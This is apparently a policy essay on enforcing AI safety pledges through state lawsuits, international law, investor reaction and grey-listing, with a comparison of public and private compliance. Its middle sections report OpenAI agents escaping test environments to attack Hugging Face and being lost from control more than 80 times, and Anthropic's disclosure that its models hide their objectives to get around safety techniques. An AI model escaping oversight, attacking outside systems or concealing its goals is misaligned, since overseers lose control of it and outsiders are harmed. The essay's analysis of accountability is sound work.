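California's Unfair Competition Law is the most flexible option. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the Attorney General can use it to ask a judge for an injunction, which orders a company to stop or change what it is doing. SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for injunctions. The maximum fine under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading leaflet or advertisement as a separate violation. In 2020 a San Diego judge found that Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants had violated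 this law and a companion advertising law about 275,000 times, and ordered the company to pay $344 million. An appeal court later reduced the sum to $302 million.

Private parties can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups may struggle to show that they lost money or property, as the law has required private plaintiffs to do since 2004. Their argument relies heavily on statements about the dangers of AI from the companies' own leaders and documents. Frank statements about risk can therefore be used as evidence against the company that made them, which gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks.

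American regulators have also long punished companies for breaking promises the companies wrote themselves. No general federal law requires a business to have a privacy policy, but the Federal Trade Commission treats breaking a published one as deception. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), describe how settlements in these cases grew into something like a general law of privacy. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. This is good evidence that a false-statement penalty can give force to a self-set commitment, but enforcement required a regulator that could demand documents, supervise the company for years and return with a larger penalty.

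People injured by a model can sue for damages, and California courts have sometimes let plaintiffs use a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what a careful defendant would have done. Plaintiffs might be able to use a company's published AI safety framework the same way. Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

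SB 53 does add one useful power, by protecting some employees who report dangers to the authorities. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and amendments removed contractors from it. Winshell (2025) criticises these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An older law still protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a public body, and SB 53 adds protection for reporting a serious danger that may not be illegal. By contrast, an employee of Norland's defence laboratory who told a foreign review panel about such a danger could well go to prison.

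### California v. OpenAI

California has now used several of these powers against a frontier developer, OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. At the end of September he served a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those practices, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

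The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

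The case does not appear to depend on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. In those paragraphs, Bonta does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the fourth act on SB 53's list. A plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law can rely on a breach of almost any other statute, so SB 53 could still support the claim. But the attack fell outside SB 53's rules, which would explain why Bonta used older laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him comparing the case to one about a car or a toy.

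Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes the related charge that OpenAI withheld details about the full range of incidents it knew of. Yet during the investigation, Bonta writes, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53's duty to report incidents would probably not have produced that number.

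OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and would continue to do so.

No court has ruled on any of this, and the nuisance claim could fail. California courts made former manufacturers of lead paint pay towards removing it from homes, but in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers. The suit is poor evidence that the laws Bonta cites deter companies, since all of them were in force when the agents escaped.

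California's investigation is better evidence about who can act, because OpenAI did not consent to it and cannot end it. Other states have acted too. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that fifteen state attorneys general have demanded that the company preserve its records of the breach. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, and in one of those cases the Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. But if OpenAI gave California so little, a review panel without subpoena power should expect even less from Norland, whose officials would have better excuses for refusing.

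### What other states can do about a breach

No foreign official can serve a subpoena on Norland. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can decide a case only if the states involved have consented through a treaty, a special agreement or a standing declaration that accepts its jurisdiction. Fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force.

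Powerful states tend to withdraw their consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction when a case threatens their security. France ended its declaration of consent in 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests. The United States ended its declaration after Nicaragua sued it in 1984 for supporting the Contra rebels. The United Kingdom is now the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration, and since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other recognised nuclear powers also take part in the case. A state with a military AI programme could easily write a similar exclusion.

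The UN Security Council can punish a state without that state's consent, as it has done with sanctions on North Korea. This makes it a full enforcer against most countries. But each permanent member can veto such punishment, and the permanent members include the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based.

International law also has rules for what should follow a breach when no court can hear the case. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. A state that breaks an obligation must stop the breach and repair the damage. If it refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations to the offender. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. Their purpose must be to make the offender comply, so the law does not treat even these as punishment.

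Countermeasures between states can work quite well when the injury is clear. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from changing to smaller planes in London on its route to Paris. The United States responded by preparing to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The two countries then took the dispute to arbitration, and the tribunal found that the American measure was not clearly disproportionate. France had harmed an identifiable airline, and the United States could threaten a similar French one.

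A broken AI pledge would rarely be such a simple case. If Norland's defence laboratory skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, no other state has been injured. Under the 2001 articles, any party to a treaty that protects a common interest may demand that Norland stop, but the commission left open whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. The other states would also have to judge for themselves whether Norland had skipped the test, and they would be in the wrong if they retaliated when it had not.

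Norland could also leave the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, a few months after the United States accused it of running a secret uranium programme. A developer cannot release itself from SB 53 by giving notice, though it can lobby to weaken a bill before the legislature passes it.

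### When a state's own promise binds it

A basic hybrid treaty does not require a state to keep its pledge, but international law may, because a state can sometimes bind itself simply by making a public promise.

The main authority is the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of 1974. Australia and New Zealand had asked the ICJ to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, declined to appear and continued testing despite an interim order. In 1974, however, its president and ministers announced that France would finish atmospheric testing that year. The Court held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return. The Court then closed the case, reasoning that the dispute had disappeared.

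France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests, but in 1995 it announced a new series of underground tests. New Zealand went back to the Court, which refused to reopen the case because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric testing. The outcome depended on what the promise covered, as did OpenAI's argument about the words "in conjunction with".

Later law has made it harder to bind a state in this way. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, an ICJ chamber held that a remark by Mali's president to a journalist about accepting a mediator's border did not bind Mali. Under the International Law Commission's 2006 guiding principles, a declaration creates obligations only if it is made in clear and specific terms, and any doubtful terms are to be read narrowly. A pledge against "substantial" help with biological weapons might therefore bind Norland to very little. Norland could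 also remove the doubt by stating in the pledge that it has no legal force.

In a unanimous advisory opinion of July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the ICJ concluded that a party to the Paris Agreement has only limited discretion over the content of its climate plan (NDC), less than many states had claimed. Besides being filed on time, each plan must go further than the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and the parties' plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Parties must exercise stringent due diligence both in writing their plans and in carrying them out. A state that fails in these duties commits a wrongful act and may owe compensation if someone can show that the failure caused the harm.

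The opinion helps advocates of a hybrid treaty because it shows that judges can find limits in an arrangement that seems to leave everything to the parties. However, the Court found those limits largely in the Agreement's own text, which contains a temperature goal and the phrases "highest possible ambition" and "progression". A hybrid treaty on AI would give a court much less basis for finding such limits, and AI has no agreed measure of danger comparable to a global temperature. Advisory opinions are also not binding, and this one did not name any state as being in breach.

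States also have duties that do not depend on any pledge. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, since no state may knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. A similar argument could apply to a government that knew a laboratory on its soil was running AI agents that attacked foreign hospitals. But the victims might wait a long time for compensation. The Court ordered Albania to pay the United Kingdom about £844,000, and the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

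### Governments that paid for false figures

International bodies have occasionally punished governments for false reporting, which is close to what a hybrid treaty would need. In July 2015 the Council of the EU fined Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. Spain had therefore understated its deficit by about €1.9 billion, and the European Commission blamed serious negligence by the regional audit office. Spain challenged the fine in the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017. Austria was fined €26.8 million in 2018 over misreported debts in Salzburg.

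The EU could fine Spain because Spain had already accepted the rules. After Greece's false deficit figures helped to start the euro crisis, the member states and the European Parliament adopted a regulation in 2011 that allowed fines for misreported deficits and debts. The regulation gave the Commission power to investigate, including by visiting the offices concerned, and the EU's court already had jurisdiction. The debts were also easier to verify because unpaid hospital suppliers keep their invoices. Even so, the fine was roughly 0.002% of Spain's annual output, when the regulation allowed up to 0.2%. It was also for negligence by a regional office, which was probably easier for other governments to punish than deliberate deceit by a prime minister.

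Argentina's misreporting was more deliberate. From 2007 its government interfered with the national statistics office, which began to report inflation far below independent economists' estimates. The economist Alberto Cavallo used online supermarket prices to estimate, in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), that inflation was almost three times the official rate. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data on inflation and growth, the first time it had censured any member for this. The censure carried no fine, but Argentina could have lost access to IMF loans and eventually been expelled. Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had overhauled the statistics office.

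The IMF had two advantages that a treaty on AI might lack. First, every member accepts a duty to supply accurate data when it joins, and the Executive Board can find a breach over that member's objection. Second, outsiders could measure prices for themselves. Argentina's government saw this as a threat and fined private economists who published their own inflation estimates. Outsiders can similarly test a model that Norland's company sells to the public, but not one that Norland's defence laboratory keeps on a classified network.

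It is hard to say how much the censure achieved. Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006, so it had little to lose immediately, and it made the most thorough repairs only after an election. A London court imposed a much larger cost in 2023, when it ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion to holders of securities linked to economic growth. The court found that the government had miscalculated what it owed when it changed the base year of its growth figures. It had jurisdiction because Argentina had agreed to English law and English courts to sell the securities. A government will accept an outside enforcer if it wants something badly enough, and Norland might do so in return for advanced chips or access to foreign models.

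Governments can also prosecute the people who produce their figures, whereas a company can dismiss an honest safety researcher but not put one on trial. Andreas Georgiou, who took over Greece's statistics agency in 2010 and corrected its deficit numbers, faced years of prosecution. A Greek court convicted him in 2017 for sending the figures to the EU without his board's approval, although the EU's statisticians had repeatedly endorsed them.

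### Domestic courts as enforcers

A state's own courts can enforce its commitments. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights. They also noted that the government had once planned a 30% cut and had not adequately explained why a smaller one was now enough. Emissions in 2020 were just over 25% below the 1990 level, though the pandemic contributed to the drop.

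Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went almost as far in *Neubauer* in 2021. It held that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it left so much of the emissions cuts until after 2030 that it threatened the future freedom of the young people who had sued. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

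These rulings moved two governments further than most international reviews have, so Norland's own courts may well be the best available substitute for an attorney general. But the courts would have to be independent, and citizens would need a right that the government's policy infringed. In the United States, a federal appeal court dismissed a similar case, *Juliana v. United States*, in 2020 because it held that judges had no power to order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted. The Dutch and German judges could also check their governments' emissions in published statistics.

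Secret activities are much harder to bring before a judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it because the plane had been testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment. Norland might likewise cite secrecy if a judge asked about its defence laboratory.

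Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson argue in *Law for States* (2009) that constitutional law has the same difficulty as international law, because nobody stands above the state to enforce it. Scholars often regard international law as barely law at all for this reason, yet take constitutional law for granted. A constitution tries to bind the state, which controls the police and the army, while a constitutional court controls neither. The Supreme Court declared school segregation unlawful in 1954, but nine black students were able to attend a high school in Little Rock three years later only because President Eisenhower decided to send federal troops. In Goldsmith and Levinson's view, the important distinction is between law for states and law for everyone else, and domestic courts are in the same position as the ICJ whenever they try to control their own government.

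If Goldsmith and Levinson are right, the Dutch government obeyed the *Urgenda* ruling because Dutch politicians accept that governments obey courts, and no one could have forced it to close a power station. The ruling is then weaker evidence of an enforcer than it appears. This weakens arguments that apply evidence about companies to states, because OpenAI would face the state's bailiffs if it ignored a judgment. However, governments comply with constitutional rulings most of the time, so law can restrain a state even when no higher power can enforce it.

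However, constitutional law has more support than an AI treaty would. Voters notice when a government defies a court, opposition parties may want the same court's protection one day, and civil servants may refuse an unlawful order. Few voters would notice that Norland had changed a capability threshold. Constitutional and international law, which Goldsmith and Levinson compare, also differ in how much their courts depend on a government's consent. A Dutch court could hear Urgenda's case without the government's consent, but the ICJ would generally have needed it.

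### Reciprocity and retaliation

States can respond to a breach by withdrawing their own cooperation, which companies mostly cannot do. Competition law would make it risky for Anthropic and Google to agree to punish OpenAI. The nearest equivalent among companies is a clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That clause protects OpenAI's competitive position but does little to make the rival adopt comparable safeguards.

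Among states, reciprocity can sustain rules that no court enforces. James Morrow found in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) that warring states in the twentieth century matched each other's conduct more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. States complied best with the ban on chemical weapons, whose use commanders control and an enemy can easily detect, and worst with the rules protecting civilians, which any soldier can break.

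An AI pledge only partly resembles the ban on chemical weapons. A government can control what its laboratory trains, but other states may not detect a breach. The threat to respond in kind is also credible only for some promises. If Norland and a rival have both promised to delay a powerful model, Norland knows that the rival could go ahead once Norland broke its promise, which would hurt Norland. But the rival would gain little by dropping a promise to test its models for dangerous behaviour in response to a breach by Norland, because the rival's own citizens would bear much of the risk.

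States can retaliate in other fields, with tariffs or limits on chip exports, and they often don't need proof that would satisfy a court. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face, Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage, and it would eventually lead to "an indictment or sanctions". But that would be a response to an attack, which has a victim, while a broken pledge may not. A weak state also has few ways to retaliate against a strong one, whereas California's Attorney General can sue a rich developer as easily as a poor one.

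Retaliation can also destroy the agreement it is meant to protect. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia denied it. After five years of accusations and sanctions, the United States left the treaty in August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. Russia kept its missile, and neither country was still obliged to give up such weapons.

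## Whether investors discipline companies and states, from market studies

Investors can punish a company for breaking a promise by selling its shares, without needing a subpoena or a judge. Lenders can similarly punish a government by charging it more to borrow. If they did so reliably, a hybrid treaty could manage with a weak enforcer, because publishing Norland's failures would raise its borrowing costs.

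### How investor scrutiny is supposed to work

Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, and a newspaper reports that it released one untested. Investors estimate what this will cost the company in fines, damages and lost customers, and pay less for its shares. The managers mind because they own shares and because the company may want to sell more. Shareholders who bought at the old price can also sue if the company misled them about something important. American law is strictest about the documents a company files to sell shares, where the company is liable for a serious misstatement even if it believed what it wrote. SB 53, by contrast, excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

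These lawsuits also give companies a reason to be vague. Courts usually dismiss claims about statements like "safety is our priority" on the ground that no sensible investor relies on such statements. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a federal judge in Texas dismissed investors' claims about many of BP's general assurances and let only claims about some of its more specific descriptions of its safety programme continue.

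American authorities have begun to punish companies that exaggerate about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. A year later federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by falsely claiming that AI completed purchases, when workers overseas did. The case closest to a safety promise involves Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of overstating what the scanners could detect, and Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

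In all these cases, the alleged victims were customers or investors. It is less clear that anyone with money at stake would object if a company misled the public about a danger to other people.

### Share prices after pollution and after fraud

Pollution offers a test because it mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured each company's "abnormal return", the change in its share price beyond what the wider market would predict, over the two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% after an allegation and 1.58% after formal charges. Mirova, an asset manager, gives these figures in its summary of the research, which has the same title.

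Investors do notice violations, but when Karpoff and colleagues compared the lost market value with the fines, damages and clean-up costs, the two were of similar size. If a company loses $20 million in value and later pays $20 million in penalties, the expected penalties explain the whole loss, leaving nothing to attribute to reputational damage. The researchers concluded that the law disciplines polluters and that reputation adds little. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this result and repeated the test on more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

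Fraud is very different. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. If false accounts had inflated a company's value by $100 million, the company typically lost that $100 million and about $308 million more when the truth came out. About $36 million of the extra loss reflected expected legal penalties. The other $271 million or so was lost reputation, meaning that investors expected customers, suppliers and lenders to demand better terms in future.

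The likely explanation is that people who have been cheated, or fear being next, can take their business elsewhere, while a polluter's neighbours were never its customers. An AI catastrophe would also mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developer, so most promises in a safety framework look more like the pollution case. Some promises are exceptions, since a bank that lets Claude write its software would care a great deal if Anthropic had misdescribed the risk of sabotage.

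If pollution is the better comparison, investors react to the legal penalty but add little punishment of their own. They would then have almost nothing to react to under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and nothing under a treaty with no penalty.

None of these studies measured how investors respond to an AI safety framework, and a study that tried would have few usable share prices. When Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI published their frameworks for SB 53, none of them was publicly traded. Google, Microsoft and Meta were, but they earn most of their money from other businesses, so a revised framework would have to matter enormously to affect their share prices. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would be the obvious event to study, but OpenAI was not yet listed when it happened.

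### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave ordinary investors their first chance to price a company whose brand is safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". These disclosures are more candid than most statements in the frameworks, probably because a company that leaves a risk out of its prospectus can be sued when the risk materialises.

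However, the law only requires companies to disclose risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. An investor who cares only about returns can also sensibly ignore the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a correct bet.

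Investors might even prefer less caution. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In February, for example, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and according to Nolan a divided appeal court upheld that designation in September. A shareholder could reasonably conclude that keeping this promise cost the company more than breaking it would have.

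Shareholders who do want more safety have little power to demand it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over that balance. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

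New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion (BFM Bourse, *Le superviseur des fonds de pension des employés municipaux new-yorkais*). On 18 November, the day before trading began, a coalition that included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

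Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares rose on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows.

This rise alone doesn't prove that investors don't care about safety. Banks usually set the offer price low, and American shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, so a 17% rise is ordinary. The statement also mostly repeated criticisms that investors could already have read, and a share price should move only on new information. Still, investors bought the shares with the criticism available to them. They had reacted to weaker sales a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic's implied value fell by about 4% on news of slower growth, according to Mowshowitz's reading of prediction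 markets.

### Lenders and the Financial Action Task Force

States have no shareholders. The nearest equivalent is the banks and funds that lend to a government and to businesses on its territory. The best-known attempt to put them to work is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It cannot fine anyone. Its procedure runs roughly as follows:

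1. Officials from other countries assess a country's laws against 40 recommendations that are the same for everyone. They then visit, usually for about two weeks, to see whether the laws work in practice. The FATF publishes their ratings.
2. A country with poor ratings normally gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF's members can agree to put it on a public "grey list", with a plan of what it must fix. A harsher blacklist is for the worst cases, such as North Korea.
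3. Banks respond to the list. They look harder at transactions with the country, charge more for them or close accounts.
4. The country leaves the list when assessors have visited again and confirmed that it has carried out the plan.

Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions on transactions, but banks react to it because their own regulators expect them to take extra care with risky countries, and mistakes are expensive. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 after American authorities accused it of letting Mexican drug cartels launder money through its accounts. A bank in London can use the grey list to identify, at little cost, countries where its business might lead to a fine.

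The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works when the international body is a credible judge and the countries it judges compete for capital. She found that listed countries became more likely to outlaw the financing of terrorism in the way the FATF wanted.

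In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, using data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investors, so the researchers used a machine-learning method to choose, from a long list, the characteristics they most needed to adjust for.

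That is a very large effect, since many developing countries attract little more than that in a normal year. The result is statistically significant, but the method can adjust only for factors that have been measured. If a corruption scandal both frightened investors and led the FATF to list the country, the estimate could include some of the scandal's effect.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing cases just either side of the cutoff for listing, which should be similar in other respects. Inflows near the cutoff fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is a much smaller effect but still serious for a poor country. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after delisting, perhaps because banks that have closed accounts in a country are slow to reopen them.

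Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report results that, like those of some earlier studies, cast doubt on the idea that pressure from investors drives blacklisted governments to reform. Governments may reform because the list embarrasses them, or because their finance ministers believe that investors will withdraw, whether or not they would. Either motive would still be useful to a treaty. But a finance ministry that bluffed once about AI might not be believed again, so a treaty would be safer relying on real losses.

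### Whether lenders could enforce an AI pledge

The FATF gives banks a common standard, an outside verdict and a reason to care, and a hybrid treaty in its basic form provides none of these. Since each state writes its own pledge, a bank could not easily tell whether Norland's was better or worse than its neighbour's. The treaty could avoid this problem by judging states only on their procedural duties. A public list of states that had missed a deadline, hidden an incident or turned away the review panel would hold every country to the same standard, but it would not catch a state that published a worthless pledge on time.

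Reviewers whom lenders trust would have to reach the verdict, which is harder when much of the evidence is secret. Unlike money laundering, which leaves traces in commercial banks around the world, a skipped test in Norland's defence laboratory leaves none.

A bigger obstacle is that lenders have no financial reason of their own to punish a broken pledge. A bank that moves drug money can be fined, but a fund that buys Norland's bonds loses nothing if Norland's laboratory breaks its pledge. The fund might even gain, if investors expect Norland to grow faster by ignoring safety. Governments would have to impose a cost on lenders, for example by making banks carry out expensive checks before they finance data centres in a listed country. This might work quite well on Norland, which needs foreign money to build them. But it would also make the treaty more like sanctions, and states might refuse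 to join for that reason.

The FATF grey-listed neither the United States nor China, although it gave the United States its lowest rating in 2016 for rules on identifying who really owns a company and found serious weaknesses in China's system in 2019. Its members decide by consensus. Much of the list's force also comes from banks' fear of American regulators and of losing access to dollars, and the United States can hardly use that pressure against itself.

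Lenders also do not reliably punish the American government when an outside body judges it unfavorably. In August 2011, the rating agency Standard & Poor's removed the government's top credit rating for the first time. Frightened investors bought more American government bonds, and the interest rate on ten-year debt fell from about 2.6% to 2.2% within a week. China's government borrows mostly at home, often from banks that it owns.

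Bond markets can still put pressure on a large state. In April 2025 President Trump paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, as investors sold American bonds and borrowing costs jumped. But the tariffs threatened those investors' returns within months, whereas a missed safety test at a military laboratory would not, and the investors would probably never hear of it.

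## Public and private bodies compared under the same rules

Share prices are little help in understanding Norland's defence laboratory, because a laboratory and a listed company differ in almost every way. But some public bodies do the same work as private companies, under the same statute and regulator. For example, a city hospital and a private one run similar boilers, and the same officials check their emissions. Comparing such bodies comes closer than any other evidence to isolating the effect of the type of actor.

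### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro (2015) start from the usual assumption that an organisation obeys a rule when it expects to lose more by breaking it than by obeying. They argue that public bodies differ from companies in both respects. New filters cost a city and a company the same, but the city's manager must persuade politicians to raise taxes or charges to pay for them, while a company can more easily pass the cost on to its customers. The city also loses less by breaking the rule, because it has few competitors who could take its customers and its political allies may win it an exemption.

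A regulator has more to lose by punishing a public body than a private one. A fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and a public body is more likely to get the fine overturned. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to close a public body. Konisky and Teodoro give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could hardly shut down the US Navy.

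The theory is weak where Konisky and Teodoro count lost shareholder value among a company's costs of breaking the rules, because the study of polluters they cite, by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, suggests that investors impose little penalty beyond the legal ones.

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on two American laws. They studied compliance with the Clean Air Act at 3,102 power plants (346 owned by governments) and 1,009 hospitals (186 owned by governments) from 2000 to 2011. They studied compliance with the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013 at 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, only 480 of which were private. They compared facilities within the same US state and year, and adjusted for size, earlier violations, earlier enforcement, and the surrounding county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. For water utilities, they also adjusted for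 the system's age and water source. Without these adjustments, a city hospital might look careless only because it served a poor area.

Public bodies did worse on every measure of compliance, and regulators fined them less often:

| Outcome | Public bodies compared with similar private ones | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point, on a base near 11% |
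| High-priority Clean Air Act violation in a year | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point, on a base near 5% |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | 0.02 per utility per year |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | 0.18 per utility per year |
| Fine for a Clean Air Act violator | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points |

*Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), a short summary for policymakers, gives only the relative differences, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. In absolute terms, about 110 of every 1,000 plants and hospitals break the Clean Air Act in a typical year, and public ownership adds about ten. Compared with a private water utility, a public one commits one extra health violation roughly every 50 years and one extra monitoring violation, such as a missed sample or a late report, every five or six years. The differences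 in punishments other than fines were small enough to be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about whether ownership affects water utilities' compliance. Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, used data on every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that it generally does not. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier paper's own results show several differences between public and private systems, and that these broadly match their own findings after allowing for the different methods. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, found that public systems broke more health rules but fewer monitoring and reporting rules. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?*, which covers 52,011 systems in the same years as Konisky and Teodoro, reports that private systems did worse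 on both kinds of rules, especially monitoring and reporting.

Size probably explains some of this. Konisky and Teodoro excluded utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, which make up more than nine in ten systems. Many small private systems belong to trailer parks or homeowners' associations, which have nobody to fill in the forms. A large investor-owned utility is a better stand-in for OpenAI than these are, so Konisky and Teodoro's sample suits this comparison better. However, monitoring violations are the nearest thing in these data to a breach of a procedural duty. If the result on monitoring reverses when the sample changes, it is weak evidence that states would neglect procedural duties more than companies do.

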